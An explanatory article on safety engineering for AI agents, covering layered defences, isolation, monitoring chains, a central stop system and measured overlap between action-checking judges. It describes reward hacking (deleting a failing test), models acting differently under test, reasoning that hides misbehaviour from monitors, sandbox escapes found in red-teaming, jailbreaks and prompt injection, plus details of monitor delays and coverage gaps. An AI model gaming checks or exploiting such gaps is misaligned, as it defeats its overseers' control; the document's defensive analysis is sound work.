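# Safety principles for autonomous AI systems: defence in depth, safety by design and iterative deployment with red teaming

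## The three principles and what makes agents different

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and permissions so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It can edit files, run programs, search the web or send messages, and it chooses the order of these steps as it goes. Its mistakes can change files, accounts and machines as well as produce bad text.

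Developers who want to prevent this borrow from industries that have run dangerous or fragile systems for decades. *Defence in depth*, which took shape in nuclear power, means relying on several layers of protection rather than one. *Safety by design*, which chemical engineers worked out most fully, means designing a system to remove or reduce a hazard, instead of adding a check afterwards. *Iterative deployment*, which is common among software companies, means expanding a system's use in steps, monitoring it, keeping the option to stop, and applying the lessons of each step before the next. Many of those lessons come from *red teaming*, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do.

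A *safeguard* is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. A *layer* is a safeguard that can still stop or limit harm after another has failed. For example, a second door behind the first is a layer, while a stronger lock on the first door only improves an existing safeguard.

### Defence in depth

Reactor designers first relied on several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explained in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) that this was not enough, because nothing protected the barriers. Engineers therefore added levels of protection, each meant to act when the one before it fails. Early plants had three: cautious design with wide margins, control systems that catch abnormal operation, and engineered safety features that control accidents. The core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 and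 the Chernobyl accident in 1986 turned attention to accidents that designers had not planned for. Two more levels were added, one for managing severe accidents and one for emergency response outside the plant. The IAEA still uses five levels to assess plants in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

Prevention comes first because a plant behaves predictably near its normal state but not once it is damaged, so measures for the late stages of an accident are harder to rely on. The IAEA also says that having the other levels does not justify running a plant with one missing. It wants the levels to be independent because a fire or an earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several levels fail together.

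In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident requires holes in many slices to line up for a moment. Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, the slips and violations of people at the controls, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Others come from latent conditions, which arise when designers and managers make decisions that leave behind an untrustworthy alarm or an unworkable procedure, sometimes for years. Latent conditions are the more useful target, because an organisation can find and repair them before an accident happens.

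The size of the holes in an AI safeguard can be measured by its *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions that it fails to stop. Multiplying the miss rates of several layers gives a tiny combined rate, but this assumes that the layers fail independently. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, points out that in hospitals the holes line up more often than independence would predict. Several layers also failed together in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

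### Safety by design

The owner of a tank of flammable liquid can add alarms and sprinklers, or can ask whether the plant needs so much of the liquid. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz raised this question in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". In 1974, a plant that oxidised cyclohexane at Flixborough in England had leaked, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. Kletz explained in *Inherently Safer Plants* that such plants held so much hot liquid because each pass converted little of the raw material and most of it had to be recirculated, so the process was hazardous partly because it was inefficient. The toxic chemical that leaked at Bhopal in 1984 was one of many that companies found convenient, but not essential, to store.

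Kletz's remedies were to use less of the hazardous material, use a safer one, use it in a milder form, or eliminate the equipment or operation. A water spray against fire is an active measure, because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive, which is better, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Of the possible protections against fire, Kletz counted only the use of a material that does not burn, because it removes the hazard.

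Workplace safety has a broader ranking of the same kind. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, lists five types of measure in order of preference:

1. elimination of the hazard
2. substitution of something safer
3. engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation
4. administrative controls, such as training and rules about access
5. personal protective equipment

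The upper types work better because they need little human action. Training and protective equipment need people to do the right thing every time.

The ranking applies fairly well to agents. Elimination might mean never giving the agent the password to the customer database. A *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach, is an engineering control. A rule that staff must review the agent's changes is an administrative control. An instruction telling the model to leave the database alone also ranks near the bottom, because it works only as long as the model follows it.

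Safety by design is limited because some hazards cannot be removed without making the system less useful. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2012) observes that the property that makes a material hazardous is often the one that makes it useful. Petrol, for example, has to burn to work as a fuel. Similarly, an agent with no access to files is very safe but cannot fix bugs. Hendershot also warns that a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. Controls must manage the risk from any hazard that has to remain.

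### Iterative deployment and red teaming

Software companies release new versions in steps because tests miss some defects. Test environments differ from the real service, and no set of tests covers every situation. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers who run large services, describes the usual method. Engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version, compare it with the old one, and then widen the release or withdraw it. If a new version fails on 20% of requests, releasing it to 5% of the traffic makes only 1% of all requests fail, and the engineers learn nearly as much as they would from a full release.

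That arithmetic depends on harm growing with exposure, as it does for failed web requests. This may not hold for agents, since a single agent in a small trial can cause large, permanent harm. The trial also has to resemble real use. Google notes that some defects appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour will miss them.

In 2019 OpenAI applied a similar idea to a whole model. It released its language model GPT-2 in versions of increasing size and studied the risks and benefits between releases. By the time it published the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), other groups had already released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". Unlike a canary release, however, these releases could not be reversed, because OpenAI published the model's weights, which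 anyone could copy and keep. It could only withhold the next version. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw a version it has already released.

*Internal deployment* means that a developer's own staff use a model before or without its public release. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place.

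Red teaming is the oldest of these practices. In Kriegsspiel, the tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In computing, the practice seems to be older than the name. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency with the first red teams for computer systems, in the 1980s, but The CyberWire, a security news outlet, reports that the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against the Multics operating system. In the modern definition, from the glossary entry *red team* by NIST, the US standards agency, the attackers are authorised and aim to improve the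 defence.

Good red teams are rare. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the department's record "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence and tried to guess what their sponsor wanted to hear. Others were so removed from decision-making that nobody used their findings. The Board's favourite example of a good red team was a US Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in the country's missile submarines since the early 1970s. That team had access to the details, was free to criticise, and answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order repairs.

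### What an agent consists of

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI. The model, usually a large language model, plans the work and chooses each action. Tools are the functions it uses to act. Some only fetch information, such as a file or a web page, and others change things. Memory stores earlier results and past actions, within one session or across many. Permissions determine which files, accounts and networks the tools can reach. The surrounding software connects these parts. It passes the task to the model, receives a request to use a tool, runs the tool, and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to choose its next action. This loop repeats until the model stops or is interrupted.

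That something may be a *monitor*, which is a person, program or model that reviews an agent's behaviour and can raise an alarm or stop it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts such checks as part of the agent, along with the logs that let people reconstruct a run and the channel through which a person can approve a step or take over.

Making an agent more flexible almost always makes it less secure. Kim and colleagues compare agents along seven dimensions, including how far the developer can trust the input, who sets the workflow and how long memory lasts. A chatbot with no tools and no outside data is at the safe end of all seven. Each capability that makes an agent more useful, such as reading arbitrary web pages, keeping persistent memory or using tools from unknown developers, gives an attacker another way in.

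### Where harm can enter

Suppose a customer of an invoicing software company reports that invoices dated 29 February crash the program, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent reads the report, searches the code, looks up a date-handling library on the web, installs it, edits two files, runs the tests and submits the change. Harm can come from four sources during this routine task.

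The user may be malicious. For example, the person requesting the "fix" may want it to contain a backdoor into the customers' accounts, in which case the agent does harm by following instructions.

An agent can be attacked through the material it reads, even when its user is honest. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in that material to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In this example, the instructions could be in the customer's bug report or on the library's web page. The attack is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, and nothing guarantees that it will keep them apart. In a chatbot the damage may end with a misleading answer, but Qi and colleagues stress that in an agent the same attack can run code or send data away. They cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially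 written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Material can also be harmful without containing instructions. The library itself may be malicious software, and the agent may install it without detecting this.

The agent may make a harmful mistake even when nobody is hostile. It might misread the cause of the crash, change how the program stores every date, and then make six more edits that depend on that change. Qi and colleagues point to this kind of cascade, in which a minor error early in a run leads to actions with large effects later.

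The last source is *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and user did not intend. Suppose the agent deletes the failing test instead of repairing the code, so that all tests now pass. It has met its literal goal in a way the engineer would have forbidden, had the engineer thought of it. Unlike an honest error, this does not involve misjudging the facts.

These four causes can be hard to tell apart from a log. Any of them could lead an agent to delete a test, and the record might look identical in each case. This is one reason to value safeguards that work whatever the cause. Checking who the users are helps only against malicious users, and filtering web pages helps only against hostile material, but an agent without access to customer accounts cannot misuse them for any reason.

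### Where agents strain the principles

All three principles come from work on reactors, chemical plants and conventional software. Agents differ from these systems in ways that weaken unstated assumptions behind the principles.

**Speed and long runs.** The IAEA found that in most severe reactor accidents a substantial period passes before core damage becomes unavoidable, and accident management consists largely of using that time well. An agent can delete a database faster than a person can read the alert. It may also do so many hours into a run, when nobody is watching; Qi and colleagues describe human oversight of agents as increasingly intermittent. A safety layer that relies on a person reading alarms therefore offers less protection than it would in a control room, unless the software holds risky actions until the person has answered. Long runs also make staged release harder, because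 an hour's trial cannot reveal a fault that takes a day to develop.

**Learned behaviour.** Aircraft engineers write down what a system must do, analyse the hazards, specify how the system will work, and then verify that the built system matches the specification. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accidents in modern aircraft have come from failures in this last step. They came from flawed safety requirements, as in the 737 MCAS crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. For an AI model, both verification and hazard analysis are weak. Its behaviour comes from training, so there is no full specification to verify it against. A general-purpose model also goes into many products, so its developer cannot list the hazards of each.

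Bloomfield and Rushby take remedies from critical systems. One is to pair a component that engineers cannot vouch for with a simple guard that they can. Another is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use must be stated because the hazards lie in the system's surroundings as much as in the model.

**Agents can search for ways round obstacles.** In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes line up by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. An attacker, though, looks for the holes. An agent with no hostile aim may in effect do the same, because persistence is part of what makes it useful, and when one tool is blocked it tries another. A layer that misses 1% of harmful attempts will stop a single attempt 99% of the time, but the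 chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure could be higher if the agent learns from each blocked attempt, or much lower if a monitor notices the early attempts and ends the run. A count of blocked actions is therefore of little use without a record of what the agent did next.

**Behaviour under test.** A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not it is being inspected, but a model can act differently in a test because it responds to everything in its input. Tests can differ from real work in small ways, such as naming a company that does not exist or leaving a password conveniently in view. If the model behaves better when such signs are present, a clean result shows only how it acts in tests. A learned association would be enough to cause this, without any plan to deceive. Either way, red teaming and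 small trials become less informative, because both assume that the system being examined is the one users will get. A *control evaluation* avoids part of this difficulty by testing whether the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were trying to cause it, so the result does not depend on the model behaving well during the test.

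## The layers of protection from training to public release

Developers of the most capable models respond to these difficulties by combining safeguards that fail in different ways. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment*, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." The company rebuilt much of its stack after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and described the result that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The stack has four layers: alignment training, isolation, safeguards that block requests or actions, and monitoring with response. The document follows a model through research, internal deployment and public release.

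### Alignment training

Alignment training changes the model itself. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and will continue almost any text, helpful or harmful. They train it first on examples of good behaviour and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grader is often another model, called a reward model.

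In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it was applying this training at more stages for its most capable models. It was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more kinds of task. It was also training models to be honest about their actions and limitations, and to stop exploiting weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight.

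OpenAI claims only that this training makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely. The method's weakness is that it reinforces whatever the grader rewards. If the grader checks only whether the remaining tests pass, a coding agent that deletes a failing test earns the same score as one that fixes the program, so training makes the deletion more common. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

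It is also hard to tell how well the training has worked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches and acknowledges that each has limits. Fixed sets of tests measure risks the developer already knows about, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Monitoring during training and use records what the model does in real work, but only once the model is already doing it. In adversarial auditing, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but failing to find problems does not prove that there are none.

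### Isolation

Isolation does not depend on the model behaving well. An agent can open a file, run a program or contact a server only if the developer has given it access.

OpenAI places three barriers around its research runs, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document. A sandbox limits the agent's permissions. A virtual machine, or simulated computer, separates the job from the physical machine. A network boundary cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. OpenAI says it designed the network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service does not by itself provide a way out of the cluster.

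Barriers like these fail when one of them has an undiscovered flaw or when they share a component. For example, a service that many jobs use can connect compartments that look separate on a diagram. By August, OpenAI had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them.

OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is better for OpenAI's red team to find these weaknesses than for a model in training to find them, but they also show that three barriers were weaker than they sounded. OpenAI had already concluded from the July incident that isolation alone cannot contain a highly capable model.

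### Safeguards that block requests or actions

A blocking safeguard checks a user's request, or an action the agent proposes, before the agent carries it out. The safeguard is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort its input into categories, which estimates whether the request or action is forbidden. The surrounding software then allows it, refuses it, or refers it to a person. OpenAI uses classifiers to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Auto-Review feature in Codex, its coding agent, assesses potentially dangerous actions and returns them to the user.

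An *activation probe* is a classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, rather than the text itself. It adds little computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research review on the forum LessWrong, describes probes as a practical part of the safety systems already in use. It also covers Google DeepMind's work on probes against cyber misuse. In that work, existing *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method, which matters because a determined attacker can make far more than a hundred attempts. The review adds that the work was about misuse by people, so it did not address whether a model could learn to evade the probe during reinforcement learning.

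Classifiers can also block legitimate requests. A security engineer testing her own company's network asks many of the same questions as an intruder, so a classifier strict enough to stop the intruder will often stop her too. OpenAI partly addresses this by giving vetted specialists access to stronger capabilities, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. Classifiers that assess one request at a time can also miss a harmful project if someone splits it into requests that each look innocent.

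### Monitoring and response

OpenAI treats monitoring and response as one layer because an alert prevents nothing until a person or a program acts on it.

The most useful thing for a monitor to read is often the *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while it works through a task. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. The deletion of the test, for example, might be ordinary tidying up, but it looks suspicious if the model has also written about getting the tests to pass without fixing the bug.

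OpenAI described its new monitoring chain in August 2026. It works as follows:

1. Activation classifiers run at every token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step. They escalate anything that looks suspicious.
2. Automated investigators, each more capable and more expensive than the one before, examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
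3. The system issues an alert. The target is 30 minutes from the moment when the monitoring system surfaces the activity.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Staff who are merely unsure have to stop the run, even if it is expensive and a deadline is close.

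The two limits are separate, so together they allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. The first limit starts only when the system detects something, so an undetected action triggers neither limit.

By October the chain had four automated stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end. OpenAI numbers these stages as layers 0 to 3, but they do not back each other up as layers normally do. If a later stage receives only what an earlier stage escalates, it can remove false alarms but cannot recover a case that the probes missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probes flag 90% of harmful episodes and each of the three later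 stages passes on 95% of the harmful episodes it receives. The share that reaches a person is 0.90 × 0.95³, or about 77%. The chain would miss the other 23%, even though no single stage misses more than 10% of the harmful episodes it receives.

OpenAI therefore looks for what the probes missed by auditing samples of internal traffic, replaying recorded incidents, simulating attacks and red-teaming the monitors.

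Filtering limits the compute needed for monitoring, since only the detectors that use the least compute have to check everything. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the agents it covers. The figure varies considerably between kinds of work. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

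Coverage matters as much as the quality of the detectors. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and left some other runs with tools unmonitored. The August rules required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, the rules covered all use with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools and most external use.

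Monitoring also depends on how much the model's reasoning reveals. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. The essay predicts that reading the reasoning will keep getting harder and will very probably stop being good enough within a year, with no promising backup in place. The activation probes are at least a partial backup, because they do not rely on what the model writes. But a probe only raises a suspicion, and the investigators that have to confirm it use the reasoning as evidence, so they are less effective when the reasoning reveals less, even if the probe works.

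### Stopping a run

Large research organisations run programs written by many people, so a stop button is of little use if each researcher has to build their own. OpenAI addresses this with a central system, announced in November in *Control Room*, that connects to every research workload that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops an agent. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked it as stopped, the software rejects the request, and the agent cannot choose another action without the model's output. The stop does not depend on the researcher's own program, so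 it works even if that program has no stop function.

The process finishes within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permission checks so that the software doesn't have to contact Control Room every time. A job that received permission just before the order can keep running until the stored permission expires. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

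Control Room also *fails closed* for frontier research. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for model output until Control Room is working again. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it. The drawback is that a fault in one system can halt all of the company's frontier research, which an organisation would accept only if it thought an unstoppable agent was worse than halted research. OpenAI's public products run on a separate, more centralised system, which has its own way to take a model offline.

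People need much longer than thirty-five seconds to make a decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that when isolation failed during a training run on 20 September 2026, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. Detection was well within OpenAI's target. Most of the delay came after a person had started checking, so a better detector would have saved little time. OpenAI has since automated the decision in the clearest case. If the monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the job automatically.

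### How the weight shifts between stages

OpenAI uses all four layers throughout, but it does not rely on them equally. The table follows the summary by 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use inside isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
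| Public release | Wide use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

A model is least trustworthy during research. It may not have finished its safety training, and OpenAI says that, given the current state of the science, it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Blocking may also be weak, sometimes on purpose. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the cyber tests that led to the July incident ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. When alignment and blocking are both weak, isolation and monitoring have to provide most of the protection, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline.

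The company gives two more reasons for strict controls at this stage. Research can involve larger groups of agents than any customer would use, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also produces enormous numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

When OpenAI's staff begin to use the model for their own work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, because an assistant with none of these would be of little help. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It is arguably a bigger step than public release, since an agent that misbehaves inside the company can alter the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

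Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others are closer to real work: they replay records of past Codex work and measure how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. Staff then use the model with the same misuse classifiers that will apply at public release. By default, staff who use Codex must have Auto-Review switched on. The monitors look especially for agents that send confidential data where it should not go.

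Some developers seem to have been less careful. The research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This does not contradict OpenAI's account, because they were speaking about AI companies in general, a month and a half before OpenAI published it. Developers may be tempted to skip such safeguards because they slow down the people who build the product, and customers do not notice their absence.

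Public release sharply increases the number and variety of users, tasks and environments, and some users want to cause harm. Isolation is less effective here because customers connect agents to their own files and accounts. OpenAI runs more evaluations before release, attacks the model with an automated system, and publishes the results in a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. It rechecks alerts from the internal stage in case the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

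After release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users involved in cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or *distillation*, which is the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities through its outputs. They also look for misbehaviour by the model itself. They act too late to block the first harmful request, but they can combine evidence from several accounts to catch a harmful project that a classifier would miss because it was split into parts.

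A model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

### How other developers arrange their layers

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model through robust training and *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge unaided. The second is system-level security, such as monitoring and access control, which should limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. OpenAI's isolation, blocking and monitoring would all belong to the second line.

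The grouping is coarser than OpenAI's, but it is useful for checking whether each safeguard would still work if the training had failed. Isolation clearly would, whereas a classifier that guards against malicious users may not if nobody has tested it against a model that is trying to get past it.

Anthropic organised its protections around particular threats when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its report on activating AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards tied to a capability threshold, describes two groups of measures. The first was meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It combined classifiers that checked conversations in real time with monitoring for jailbreaks and quick fixes for any that were found. The second protected the model's weights from theft, with measures such as requiring two people to approve access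 and limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. Both groups dealt mainly with dangerous people, whereas OpenAI's 2026 account covers dangerous behaviour by the model at least as much. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so its present arrangements may differ.

According to Constantin, in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, but Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

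Surveys of the industry include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which is missing from OpenAI's four layers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers five practices across frontier developers: data filtering, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise puts measures that limit a model's capabilities in a separate category from those that align its behaviour. Filtering is closer to safety by design than to a further layer, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot reveal the method when a jailbreak succeeds. Filtering helps much less with a coding agent, because its dangerous skills are largely the same ones its users need.

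Neither survey has a separate heading for isolation, which makes sense where the main concern is a malicious customer. OpenAI relies on it heavily because in research the threat may come from the model. Monitoring, its other main protection at that stage, is listed as a separate layer from alignment but partly depends on it. The investigators use the model's own reasoning as evidence, and training that taught a model to deceive could also teach it to write reasoning that hides the deception. Alignment and monitoring would then fail for the same reason. Isolation and Control Room do not depend on the model's honesty, but Control Room stops only the jobs that a monitor or a person has told it to stop.

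## How much safety an extra layer adds

The argument for stacking safeguards is that, if they fail independently, the share of harmful actions that gets past all of them is the product of their separate miss rates. For example, if two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, only 10% × 10% = 1% get past both.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much safety extra layers could add. One technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, nine of them add no safety and the chance is 10%, a billion times higher.

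Real stacks fall somewhere in between. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same actions. For two layers that each miss 10%, a modest φ of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%. Common-cause failures can make φ high. For example, two models trained on similar text may both mistake a destructive command for routine maintenance.

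### Programs written separately that fail together

In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, so that one version's mistake would rarely appear in the others. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea on 27 independently written programs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places.

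Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown in theory that uneven difficulty is enough to cause this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of harmful actions are easy to spot and 20% are hard. Each of two layers misses 2% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones, so each misses 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently on any single action, both will miss about 3.6% of harmful actions (0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42²), because the same actions are hard for both.

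Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller found that if the versions have to use different methods, the cases that are hard for one may be easy for another. The pair can then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. If each layer in the example has its own hard 20% of cases, with no overlap, each still misses 10%, but the joint miss rate falls to about 0.4%.

The choice of method therefore matters more than who does the work. Ghanem points out that a company can meet the usual standard for independent verification by hiring an outside firm with separate staff, management and money. But if both firms use the same AI model, they may still miss the same errors. He also cites two experiments from 2026 that repeated Knight and Leveson's test with coding agents and found substantial overlap in their failures.

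### Rules and judges for agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between layers that check an agent's actions before they run. The test used 1,119 written actions, such as commands that delete data or expose credentials. Of these, 560 were labelled as actions to block, 379 as safe and 180 as deserving a warning. Only the 560 actions to block count towards the miss rates.

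One layer was a set of 174 rules, each a text pattern that the software compares with the proposed action. The other four were *judges*, general-purpose chat models that read the action and return a verdict. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the fourth was listed in Yang's records as GPT-5.5. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the correct verdict.

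Two of the Claude judges had the same miss rate, which makes them a convenient example:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The second judge removes only about half of what the first judge lets through. The rule layer removes almost nine tenths of it, even though it is less accurate than the second judge.

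Yang converts such results into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The geometric mean of two layers' miss rates is the square root of their product. If the layers are independent, their joint miss rate is the square of that mean, so the exponent n is 2. If they miss exactly the same actions, their joint miss rate equals the mean, so n is 1.

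For the two judges, the geometric mean is 0.105, so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. For the rule layer and the judge, the geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1. This second value rests on seven joint misses, and Yang's 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5, so it does not show that the pair does better than two independent layers would.

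Every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rule layer with one judge was worth between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

Yang could not establish why the judges fail together. Some of the overlap comes from actions that are hard for every judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Estimates of that share ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The rest of the overlap does not prove that the judges share a flaw.

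### Why a layer's accuracy is a poor guide

A developer choosing between two extra layers would naturally pick the more accurate one. Yang's data show why this can be a mistake. The three Claude judges together failed to stop 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding the GPT judge, which missed 9.8% on its own, stopped 13 of these. Adding the rule layer, which missed 13.9% on its own, stopped 28. (These figures count an action sent to a person for review as not stopped, so they differ slightly from those in the table.)

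The safety a layer adds depends on its miss rate on the actions that the rest of the stack has already missed. Improving a layer may leave that rate unchanged. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack stopped none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. A list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet for each group of three judges, it stopped two or three of the actions that the group had missed.

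Accuracy also matters, because an independent layer can still catch very little. The rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions in the part of the test collection that covered cloud services and infrastructure, which the basic rules were not designed for. Even if its misses were fully independent of the other layer's, it would let through about half of the dangerous actions that the other layer missed.

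The comparison also depends on how one scores a referral to a human reviewer. The GPT judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other layer. If a person always stops the action in time, that judge misses only 1.4% of the dangerous actions. It then catches 21 of the 26 that the Claude judges let through, almost as many as the rule layer's 22. If nobody responds, its advantage disappears. Yang found five conclusions that changed with the scoring, and in all five, counting a referral as a catch favoured the judge that made the most referrals. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so a developer has to measure how often reviewers respond and check whether the software holds the action while it waits.

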